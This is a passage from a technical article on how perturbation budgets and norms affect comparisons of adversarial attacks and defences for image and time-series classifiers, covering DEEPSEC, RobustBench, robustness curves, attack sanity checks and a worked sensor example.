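| Ordinary | 60% (5) | 99% (5) | 100% (5) |
| Adversarial | 38% (1) | 68% (3) | 92% (4) |
| Provable bound on the loss | 43% (3) | 57% (1) | 73% (1) |
| Margin and adversarial | 42% (2) | 63% (2) | 84% (2) |
| Margin, for L1 and L∞ | 54% (4) | 74% (4) | 91% (3) |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. Some of these changes in rank are too small to mean much. At 8/255, adversarial training is only one point behind margin training for L1 and L∞, and PGD may have missed more errors on one network than on the other. But compared with the provable bound, adversarial training goes from 5 points ahead at 1/255 to 11 behind at 4/255 and 19 behind at 8/255, which is a large change.

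Several of these networks were designed for a budget of 2/255, so 8/255 is arguably an unfair test, but a reader who sees only the results at 8/255 can't tell that the order was different at smaller budgets. Twelve of the 22 papers that Risse and colleagues surveyed gave results at a single budget, the equivalent of one column of this table.

Testing at a single budget can also favor a network trained at that budget. Risse and colleagues plotted robustness curves for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks trained at an L∞ budget of 0.1, and both curves changed slope near 0.1. They suggest that, for many images, training may have moved the decision boundary just beyond the budget. Such a network would score well at 0.1 but could fail on many images at a slightly larger budget.

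### How two classifiers can trade places at any budgets

Risse and colleagues also proved that the robustness ranking of two classifiers can flip any number of times as the budget changes. For any two finite lists of budgets with no budget in common, there is a set of inputs and a pair of classifiers, A and B, such that A is more robust at every budget in the first list and B is more robust at every budget in the second.

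The proof places all the inputs on a line. Each classifier has one boundary point and labels everything to the left of it class 0 and everything to the right class 1. A's boundary lies well to the left of B's, with no inputs between them, so both classifiers label every unaltered input correctly. The class 0 inputs lie close to A's boundary but far from B's, so small perturbations of them fool only A. Small perturbations of the class 1 inputs fool only B.

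Model A can be more robust than model B at budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 but less robust at 4/255. In an example with ten inputs, A's decision boundary is 20/255 to the left of B's. Four class 0 inputs lie 3/255 to the left of A's boundary. Six class 1 inputs lie to the right of B's boundary, two at a distance of 1/255 and four at 6/255.

| Budget | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 20% |
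| 4/255 | 40% | 20% |
| 8/255 | 40% | 60% |

Adding more groups of inputs at suitable distances produces more reversals. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not how often they occur among real networks. But it rules out any general argument that a result at one budget must also hold at a nearby one.

### Different budgets in the same norm

Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform for testing attacks and defences, in 2019. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) argues that its results are misleading, partly because of the budgets. The platform included the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, which was meant to resist L∞ perturbations below 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Ling and colleagues used budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on that dataset, roughly three and six times as large.

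A low score at 0.1 doesn't refute a claim about 0.031. A ranking at 0.1 also doesn't show which defence is best at 0.031, since the order in the five-network comparison changed between 1/255 and 4/255. A common budget of 0.1 treats all defences alike, as Ling and colleagues could argue, but it doesn't test them within the limits they were designed for. Carlini asks researchers who test a defence outside its stated limits to say so explicitly.

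Unequal budgets can also distort a comparison of attacks. In Risse and colleagues' results, raising the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 increased the adversarially trained network's error from 68% to 92%. If one paper reported PGD at 4/255 and another reported the same attack at 8/255 under a new name, the new attack would appear 24 points stronger.

A mismatch between a paper and its code can have the same effect. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini notes that the DEEPSEC paper gives a budget of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 for R+FGSM, a version of FGSM that starts with a random step. The instructions supplied with the code suggested 0.1, twice the published budget.

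DEEPSEC's comparisons would have been unreliable even at equal budgets. On MNIST at ε∞ = 0.3, DEEPSEC reported that FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of images, but Carlini's own version of the attack reached 66% on the same model. When Carlini ran the DEEPSEC version 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. With that much variation, two runs of the same attack would differ by ten points or more about 30% of the time. A ten-point gap between two attacks, each run once, is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

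Ling and colleagues also created the altered images by attacking an undefended model, then tested every defended model on those same images. This measures how well an attack transfers between models. An attack aimed directly at a defended model could do much more damage within the same budget.

### Different norms in one score

Ling and colleagues averaged each defence's results over attacks in the L∞, L2 and L0 norms, where L0 counts how many input values change. Carlini explains that a score of 60% under this method would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time when they pick a norm at random (50% L∞, 45% L2, 5% L0) and then pick a random attack in that norm. No real attacker would do this, because one who knew which attack worked best would use it every time.

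The average also depends on how many attacks of each kind the tester includes. Suppose defence A keeps 70% accuracy under each of five L∞ attacks and 30% under each of five L2 attacks, while defence B keeps 50% and 55% respectively. B has the higher average, 52.5% against 50%. If the tester adds five more L∞ attacks with the same results as the first five, A's average rises to 56.7% and B's falls to 51.7%, so A now ranks higher even though neither defence has changed.

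In DEEPSEC, Ling and colleagues highlighted NAT because it had the highest average on CIFAR-10. NAT is a simpler form of adversarial training than the PGD-based method of Mądry and colleagues. According to Carlini, earlier attacks had already shown that NAT was less accurate than that method under every norm tested.

Reporting the norms separately avoids the averaging problem, but the two norms may still rank networks differently. Risse and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained for an L2 budget of 0.1 with one trained for both L1 and L∞. The L2-trained network was more robust at an L∞ budget of 2/255, and the other was more robust at an L2 budget of 0.1. This is the opposite of what their training would suggest, and a paper that used only one of these customary budgets could have found either network more robust, depending on which budget it used.

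Measuring an attack in a norm it doesn't aim to minimise causes a related problem. Carlini points out that each attack in DEEPSEC minimises one measure of perturbation size, but Ling and colleagues compared all the attacks on every measure. An L2 attack may change a few pixels by a large amount because its budget allows this, so a large L∞ norm doesn't show that the attack is poor.

### Budgets so large that the attacks look alike

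Ling and colleagues also used L∞ budgets as high as 0.6. Carlini notes that at 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into solid grey. At 0.6, every pixel can reach any value between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever its original value, so the attacker can replace the image with any other picture at a fifth of full contrast. Any competent attack should succeed on almost every image, so success rates at this budget can't show which attack is better.

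A larger budget should not make an attack less successful, yet in DEEPSEC's results an attack on MNIST succeeded less often at a budget of 0.6 than at 0.2. As with FGSM on the engine-noise series, this suggests that the attack is weak. In the draft, Carlini attributes a similar anomaly in the same results to FGSM taking only one step.

On an undefended network, success rates can become uninformative at much smaller budgets. In the comparison by Risse and colleagues, the undefended CIFAR-10 network had an error under PGD of 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. An attack that always needs perturbations twice as large as PGD's would therefore look almost as good at 8/255, fooling this network on 99% of images against PGD's 100%. On the adversarially trained network, it would fool the model on 68% of images against PGD's 92%.

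*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) points out that minimum-norm attacks accept a perturbation of any size, so their raw success rates have the same problem. Carlini's draft calls the success rate of an unlimited attack meaningless, because such an attack should always succeed, if only by turning the image into a real example of another class. On the linear classifier at the start of this section, an optimal minimum-norm L2 attack would succeed on 100% of inputs, while an optimal L2 attack with a fixed budget of 0.5 would succeed on 25%. If we count only the minimum-norm perturbations no longer than 0.5, both rates are 25%.

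### A budget applied after standardisation

If a tester standardises the input with a standard deviation of 0.25 and then applies an L∞ budget of 4/255, the budget in pixel terms is only 1/255.

The results of Risse and colleagues show how much this mistake could matter. Suppose a tester makes it with the adversarially trained network and finds an error of 38% instead of 68%. If another tester correctly measures 57% for the network trained on a provable bound, adversarial training will seem better by 19 points, although it is 11 points worse at a true budget of 4/255.

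Such mistakes are hard to find in published papers because the printed ε is the same whether or not the code applied it correctly. A correctly applied ε can also mislead readers. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues applied a budget of 0.1 to preprocessed CIFAR-10 data, while Ling and colleagues used 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the two budgets allow different changes to the original images.

### When the same ε produces perturbations of different sizes

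Two attacks can have the same budget in the same norm and units and still use very different amounts of it. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, attacked small MNIST networks in three ways and measured the perturbations after clipping. All three attacks took a single step based on the gradient g:

- FGSM added ε · sign(g).
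- The L2 attack added ε · g/‖g‖2.
- The scaled-gradient attack added ε · g/‖g‖∞. Ismalej and colleagues call this their L∞ attack, although FGSM also has an L∞ budget.

The scaled-gradient attack changes only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full ε, and the others in proportion to their gradients. In the earlier example with the gradient (3, 4) and an L∞ budget of 0.5, FGSM raised the loss by 3.5. The scaled-gradient attack would change the input by (0.375, 0.5) and raise the loss by 3.125. The difference is much larger when most gradients are far smaller than the largest one.

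The table shows the average perturbation sizes over 1,000 test images and the accuracy of an undefended network, which was 89.3% before the attacks.

| Attack | Budget | Measured L∞ norm | Measured L2 norm | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ 8/255 (0.031) | 0.031 | 0.67 | 66.1% |
| L2 | L2 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.38 | 72.5% |
| Scaled gradient | L∞ 8/255 (0.031) | 0.029 | 0.16 | 83.8% |
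| Scaled gradient | L∞ 32/255 (0.125) | 0.114 | 0.64 | 51.4% |

At 8/255, FGSM's perturbations were four times as long in L2 as those of the scaled-gradient attack. FGSM reduced accuracy by 23.2 points, to 66.1%, while the scaled-gradient attack reduced it by 5.5 points, to 83.8%. Both attacks stayed within the L∞ budget, so this is a fair comparison of L∞ attacks, and FGSM is clearly better. The 83.8% figure is a poor estimate of the network's robustness, because its robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most the 66.1% measured under FGSM.

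The order reverses if we compare perturbations of similar L2 length instead. The scaled-gradient attack at 32/255 had about the same L2 length as FGSM at 8/255, but it reduced accuracy further, to 51.4%. This is expected because its perturbation points along the gradient, as a good L2 attack's does.

Clipping also left part of each budget unused. The L2 attack's perturbations averaged 0.38 instead of the permitted 0.5. An FGSM perturbation that changed all 784 pixels by 8/255 would have had an L2 norm of 0.88, but the measured sizes imply that FGSM changed only about 455 pixels.

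### How a weak attack can make a defence look strong

Ismalej and colleagues used the same three attacks for adversarial training, then tested each network against all of them. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs. Both training and testing used an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5.

| Attack used in training | Under FGSM | Under the L2 attack | Under the scaled-gradient attack |
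|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| FGSM | 80.4% | 80.2% | 87.8% |
| L2 | 78.5% | 79.6% | 87.3% |
| Scaled gradient | 74.6% | 77.1% | 85.5% |

When the three adversarially trained networks are tested against the same attack, the one trained on scaled gradients is the least accurate, whichever attack is used. But papers often test a defence against the attack used to train it. Tested that way, the same network seems the most robust, with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the FGSM-trained network and 79.6% for the L2-trained one. Even the undefended network scores 83.8% under the scaled-gradient attack, higher than the FGSM-trained network's score under FGSM.

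Ismalej and colleagues also measured how far each attack moved an image's representation, the list of numbers a network computes just before its final layer. By this measure, the network trained on scaled gradients was the least stable of the defended networks. They conclude that the same defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy and stability.

Ismalej and colleagues' own results suggest a simpler explanation for most of the disagreement, which is that each defence was tested against a different attack. At L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 32/255, with L2 budgets from 0.25 to 2, the network trained on scaled gradients was also the least accurate defended network under every attack. They acknowledge that the tests were unequally difficult and suggest matching budgets by measured size in future work. Their networks were small and trained on only 1,000 images, so the exact figures may not apply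 to larger networks.

### Other differences that an equal budget can hide

Even with equal budgets, success rates can have different denominators. DEEPSEC included LLC, a one-step attack that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability, and ILLC, which repeats that step. Against a network with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, LLC seemed much stronger, with a success rate of 39% compared with 16.3% for ILLC.

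Carlini found that Ling and colleagues had counted only images that first fooled the undefended model. LLC produced 134 such images from 1,000 attempts, and ILLC produced 1,000. The rates therefore correspond to about 52 images for LLC and 163 for ILLC. The other 866 LLC images were never tested on the defended network, so the total for LLC could be higher than 52.

Attacks with equal perturbation budgets may also need very different amounts of computing. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2022) points out that some attacks, including DeepFool, calculate how every input value affects every class score. This means calculating 30,720 values at each step for CIFAR-10 and 307,200 for CIFAR-100. PGD needs only the gradient of a single loss, which has 3,072 values for either dataset. One attack may therefore use far more computing than another, even if both run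 for the same number of steps.

Sheatsley and colleagues split known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They compared these on seven datasets, considering both perturbation size and the computation required. An attack's relative performance depended heavily on the dataset, the norm and whether the model had been adversarially trained. An attack that wins a fair comparison on one normally trained CIFAR-10 network may therefore lose on an adversarially trained network or another dataset.

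### Comparing RobustBench scores

Later benchmarks tried to avoid DEEPSEC's faults. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* cites several of Carlini's criticisms and reports robustness curves. For RobustBench, Croce and colleagues use one budget within each ranking and count an image as an error if any of AutoAttack's attacks succeeds, instead of averaging the results across attacks.

Within one ranking, scores are therefore much easier to compare. In 2021, the three best CIFAR-10 models at an L∞ budget of 8/255 were:

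| Rank | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy | Additional training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Real |
| 2 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Real |
| 3 | 88.50% | 64.58% | Synthetic |

By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues' network had raised the record to 73.71%. These figures compare complete models, not training methods alone. Croce and colleagues note that additional data gives a clear advantage, so the first model's two-point lead over the third may be partly due to its real images.

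Scores are harder to compare across the L2 and L∞ rankings. A higher score at an L2 budget of 0.5 than at an L∞ budget of 8/255 doesn't show that models resist L2 attacks better. On the two CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested with FAB, an L2 budget of 0.5 was only about as hard as an L∞ budget of 4/255. In *Make Some Noise*, halving the L∞ budget from 8/255 to 4/255 in training and testing raised accuracy under attack by nearly 18 points, so a gap of that size between the rankings could come from the budgets alone. The rankings also contain different models, since researchers usually train a model for the norm in which they submit it.

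The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings both use an L∞ budget of 8/255, but a lower score on CIFAR-100 does not show that a defence works less well there. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so models make more mistakes before any attack, and robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet the L∞ budget is only 4/255, so a defence with the same score on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 would have withstood perturbations only half as large on ImageNet.

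## How should a budget be chosen and reported?

It is best to measure a model's accuracy both at one fixed budget and over a range of budgets. The fixed budget allows comparison with other papers, and the range shows how much the result depends on that budget. To choose the budgets, researchers need evidence about the data, such as the distances between classes, the noise in the measurements and the labels people give to perturbed inputs.

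### What a fixed budget is good for

A fixed budget lets other researchers test a claim of robustness. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated threat model, such a claim is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also ask attackers to stay within the stated limits. If a defence claims to resist L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds with L∞ changes below 0.1 doesn't refute the claim, because on MNIST such changes can have an L2 length of almost 2.8. The result is still worth publishing, because it shows that the defence may be of limited practical use.

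Adversarial training also needs a budget to limit how far the attack can perturb the training examples. A curve of accuracy against budget can show how well the trained network does at other budgets, but the experimenter still has to choose one for training.

A test at one budget also takes fairly little compute. Scionis and colleagues measure compute in queries, which are forward or backward passes through the network. On the 13 models they held out for testing, AutoAttack needed between 192 and 6,691 queries per image at the usual L∞ budgets. Most of its queries go to images that are hard to fool, so it needed roughly 100 queries per image for each percentage point of robust accuracy. At that rate, running it at ten budgets where accuracy averages 45% would take about 45,000 queries per image.

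### Three ways to compute a robustness curve

The simplest method is to repeat a fixed-budget attack at several budgets and join the results into a curve. The tester has to choose the budgets in advance, and the curve between them is a guess.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image. Suppose the attack succeeds on an image at 32/255. The tester next tries 16/255, then 8/255 if that succeeds or 24/255 if it fails. Five such runs narrow the smallest budget to an interval of 1/255, whereas trying every multiple of 1/255 below 32/255 would take 31 runs. The accuracy at ε is the share of images whose smallest successful budget is above ε.

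Binary search works only if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. FGSM can violate this condition by overshooting, which is probably why Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020), in the conference version, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, try a series of budgets with FGSM before using binary search. An attack with a random start can also fail by chance. The search then moves to larger budgets and never retests the one that failed, so the image looks more robust than it is.

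The attack's settings must change with the budget too. For the basic iterative method with full access to the model, Dong and colleagues mostly used 20 steps of 0.15ε for each budget, which together can cover three times the budget. With a fixed step of 1/255, 20 steps could not reach the edge of a 32/255 budget, and the curve would level off because of the settings.

A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget from one run per image, but a weak attack will overstate the accuracy. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a median L2 perturbation of 1.15 for its own attack and 3.24 for the Carlini–Wagner attack on the public MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues. At a budget of 2, a curve based on the Carlini–Wagner attack would therefore show accuracy of about 50% or more, while the FAB attack reduced it to 0.2%.

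### How to tell whether an attack is good enough

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) explains why common measures are poor guides to an attack's quality. A success rate depends heavily on ε. The area under the robustness curve covers all budgets, and a smaller area means a stronger attack, but the area also depends on the model's accuracy before the attack. If two networks start at 90% and 80% accuracy and both fall in a straight line to zero at ε = 1, the areas are 0.45 and 0.40. The attack looks stronger on the second network only because that network made more mistakes before the attack.

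Their benchmark, AttackBench, corrects for this with an optimality score, the measure that Scionis and colleagues applied to AutoAttack. It compares an attack's curve with the curve for the pool's best result on each image:

(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*),

where A is the area under the attack's own curve, A* is the area under the pool's curve, and A₀ is the area if no attack ever succeeded. All three areas stop at the budget where the pool's curve reaches zero. For the network that starts at 90%, A₀ is 0.9. If A* is 0.45 and an attack leaves an area of 0.54, its score is 0.36/0.45 = 80%. A score of 100% means that the attack matches the best results in the pool.

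Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with one public library's code and 26% with another's. They trace gaps like this to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. A paper that gives only the attack's name and budget therefore omits implementation details that can matter as much as the budget.

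### Combining minimum-norm attacks

Scionis and colleagues also used this score to build combinations of minimum-norm attacks. They started with no attacks and repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack raised the average score most per added query. They built the combinations on 17 models and tested them on the other 13. Each combination produces a full curve with 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image.

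At 12,000 queries, the combination scored at least as well as AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 of the 13 models in L2 and on 10 in L∞. At the usual single budget in L2, the combination lowered accuracy at least as far as AutoAttack on all 13 models, by 1.5 percentage points more on average. At the usual single budget in L∞, it did so on only five models, and AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.2 points more on average. AutoAttack is therefore still a good choice for a test at only the L∞ budget of 8/255.

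Scionis and colleagues argue against fixed budgets mainly because model rankings depend on them. When they ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models at a range of L2 budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places across L∞ budgets. Some movement is unavoidable, because a ranking at a tiny budget mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images, and at a huge budget nearly every model fails. But the choice of budget can also affect which model comes first. One CIFAR-10 network was third at 8/255, with 66.5% against 67.8% for each of the two leaders, but came first when the models were ranked by the area under the whole curve.

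That ranking compares each model with an imaginary one that withstands, on each image, the largest perturbation any model in the pool withstood. A model's score is the area under its curve divided by the area under the imaginary model's curve. This avoids choosing a single ε, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the imaginary model fails on its last image. A model can therefore score higher for keeping its answer at budgets so large that the true label may have changed. Researchers who want one number from a curve should measure the area only up to a budget that preserves labels, and report that budget.

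More queries can only lower a measured curve. Scionis and colleagues therefore suggest rejecting a new model early if its curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve after 12,000. This saves two-thirds of the queries on the new model. But the established model's curve is also only an upper bound, so a better attack could still reverse the ranking.

They warn that the results may be unreliable for models whose gradients are misleading, because all the attacks in their pool use gradients. AutoAttack has some protection against this because it includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

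### How much the smallest harmful perturbation varies between inputs

A curve also shows how much a model's robustness varies between inputs. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured this variation for 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within a budget changes the prediction. For each correctly classified image, they searched for the largest L∞ budget at which the proof succeeds, testing values from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002.

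The results below are for two of the networks, on up to 100 training images each.

| Network | Images that withstand 0.012 | Images that withstand 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| "net" | 100% | 49% |
| "relu_4_1024" | 93% | 66% |

The networks' ranking reverses between the two budgets, but the variation among images within each network is just as important. In the second network, 7% of the images failed at 0.012 or less, while two-thirds withstood a change more than three times as large, so no single budget describes both groups.

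For 11 of the 12 networks, the values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a normal curve. Such a distribution is symmetric in ratios around its median, so if the median is 0.05 and one image in six fails below 0.025, then one in six withstands more than 0.1. The mean would be about 0.064, so reporting only the mean would overstate the robustness of a typical image. With about 100 images per network, though, the statistical test could easily have missed a moderate departure from this shape. When Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the networks with adversarial examples, the test rejected the log-normal shape on the test images in all four cases. Researchers therefore can't assume the shape of the distribution and fill in a curve from one or two points.

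A median alone can also mislead. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* gives results for two CIFAR-10 defences with the same median L∞ perturbation, 0.008, under the basic iterative method. At a budget of 8/255, one classified 12.2% of images correctly and the other 3.2%.

Images that are hard to attack on one network are not always hard to attack on another. Across pairs of the 12 MNIST networks, the average rank correlation between the test images' values was 0.39, where 1 would mean that both networks ranked the images identically. Using one network to pick "easy" or "hard" images may therefore bias a comparison with others.

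Verification is too slow for most networks. Running two verifications at a time, Bosman and colleagues needed nearly two hours per image on average, even for these small MNIST networks. On their convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, verification gave no result for between 19% and 60% of the images. Attacks remain the practical way to draw a curve for larger models, but the tester has to check that they are working.

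### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues list checks that have exposed faulty evaluations. When a check fails, it is usually because the attack is faulty or the model's gradients are misleading.

| What should happen | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Success rises as the budget grows | The attack misses perturbations that it could have used at a smaller budget |
| Success approaches 100% at very large budgets | The attack is broken, or the model's gradients mislead it |
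| Attacks with many steps beat single-step attacks | The step size is wrong, or the gradients are misleading |
| Doubling the number of steps doesn't raise success | The attack stopped too early |
| Gradient attacks beat attacks without gradients | Gradient masking |
| Attacks on the model itself beat those transferred from a similar model | Gradient masking |
| Attacks beat random noise of the same norm | The attack misses errors that are easy to find |

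The second check is whether accuracy falls to zero at large budgets. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can replace every image with the same grey square. The model can give the square only one label, so on a test set with ten equally common classes this attack succeeds at least 90% of the time. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace any image with one that the model assigns to another class, so a perfect attack always succeeds. If measured accuracy levels off at 30%, the attack is missing errors that must exist. The curve therefore has to extend well beyond the budgets of practical interest.

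For the noise check, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per input. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) describes a version that also gives a rough estimate of the smallest perturbation norm that causes an error. The tester starts with large random changes and, after each success, tries only smaller ones. If random noise causes errors that the main attack missed, the main attack needs to be improved.

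Testers should also combine attacks image by image, counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools the model on 50 of 100 images and another on 40, with ten images in common. Together they fool it on 80, so robust accuracy is at most 20%, whereas the stronger attack alone would put the limit at 50%.

Passing every check doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. Carlini and colleagues say that a completely ineffective defence could pass them all, and that some of the strongest defences fail some of them. They want testers to design new attacks for each defence, starting by asking what could defeat it.

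### A worked example for a time series

Suppose a team wants to test a classifier that detects pump faults from vibration sensor recordings. Each series has one channel and 500 steps, so d = 500. The measurements in this example are invented, but the calculations apply to any similar dataset.

The team first z-normalises every series and states that ε is in standard deviations of the individual series. The model in this example receives the normalised series directly. If the deployed software normalised each new recording itself, the attack would have to alter the raw recording and include the normalisation step.

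Next, the team removes duplicates and measures the distances between healthy and faulty series. The smallest distance is 0.9 in L∞ and 8.0 in L2. Errors become unavoidable at half these distances, so sensible budgets must stay below 0.45 in L∞ and 4.0 in L2.

The team then records the sensor with the pump switched off and finds that the readings stay within 0.02 volts of their average. In the quietest pump recordings, the standard deviation is 0.4 volts, so the noise is 0.02/0.4 = 0.05 in normalised units. In a typical recording, with a standard deviation of 1 volt, the noise is 0.02. The team chooses 0.05 as its main budget and notes that this allows changes of 2.5 times the sensor noise in a typical recording. A stricter test would give each series its own budget.

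The limit of 0.45 rules out impossible budgets, but the label may change well below it, as happened with CIFAR images. The team therefore asks engineers to label series attacked with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, mixed with unaltered ones. It makes the attacked series by attacking its most robust model, because on images, attacks on robust models mislead people more. The engineers are as accurate at 0.1 and 0.2 as on the unaltered series. At 0.4, they agree on a new label for eight series in 100, so the team sets its upper limit at 0.2.

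For the L2 tests, the team uses the largest-size rule with k = √500 ≈ 22.4 and states both the rule and d. The rule gives the following budgets.

| ε∞ | ε2 = √500 · ε∞ | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.56 | Half the main budget |
| 0.05 | 1.12 | Main result, based on sensor noise |
| 0.1 | 2.24 | Comparison with earlier studies |
| 0.2 | 4.47 (not used) | Upper limit from the engineers' labels |
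| 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 2.6 | – | Checking the attack only |

The converted value of 4.47 exceeds the L2 limit of 4.0, so the team leaves it out. The engineers' labels cover only L∞ changes, so the team needs a separate labelling test before claiming that the other L2 budgets preserve labels.

The largest budget in the table, 2.6, also comes from the data. For each series, the team finds the L∞ distance to the nearest series of the other class that the model classifies correctly, and 2.6 is the greatest of these distances. With that budget, an attacker could turn every series into one that the model assigns to the other class, so a working attack should succeed on nearly all of them. If the team's attack succeeded on only 85%, the team would need to repair it before trusting its result at a budget of 0.05.

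The team runs a fixed-budget attack at each budget and a minimum-norm attack once in each norm, then reports the size of the resulting perturbations in both norms. Suppose the L2 attack at 1.12 produces perturbations with a median L∞ norm of 0.31. That is about six times the noise limit of 0.05, so the attack relies on spikes that the sensor's noise would not produce, which readers could not tell from the L2 budget alone. If the L∞ attack at 0.05 produces perturbations with a median L2 norm of 0.6, about half the maximum of 1.12, it left many values unchanged or changed them by less than the limit.

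It also helps to divide each L2 norm by √d, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* does for ImageNet, where its models take images of different sizes. For a z-normalised series, this gives the size of the change relative to the signal, so an L2 norm of 1.12 becomes 0.05, or 5%. Readers can then compare results on series of different lengths.

The team should report how many series it attacked and whether the success rate includes series the model misclassified before the attack. With 400 test series, a robust accuracy of 70% has a sampling error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, so a two-point lead over another model is weak evidence of greater robustness. The team should also publish its code, the attack settings and the smallest successful perturbation for each series in both norms. Researchers who prefer a budget of 0.03 or 0.08 can then read off the accuracy without running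 the attacks again.
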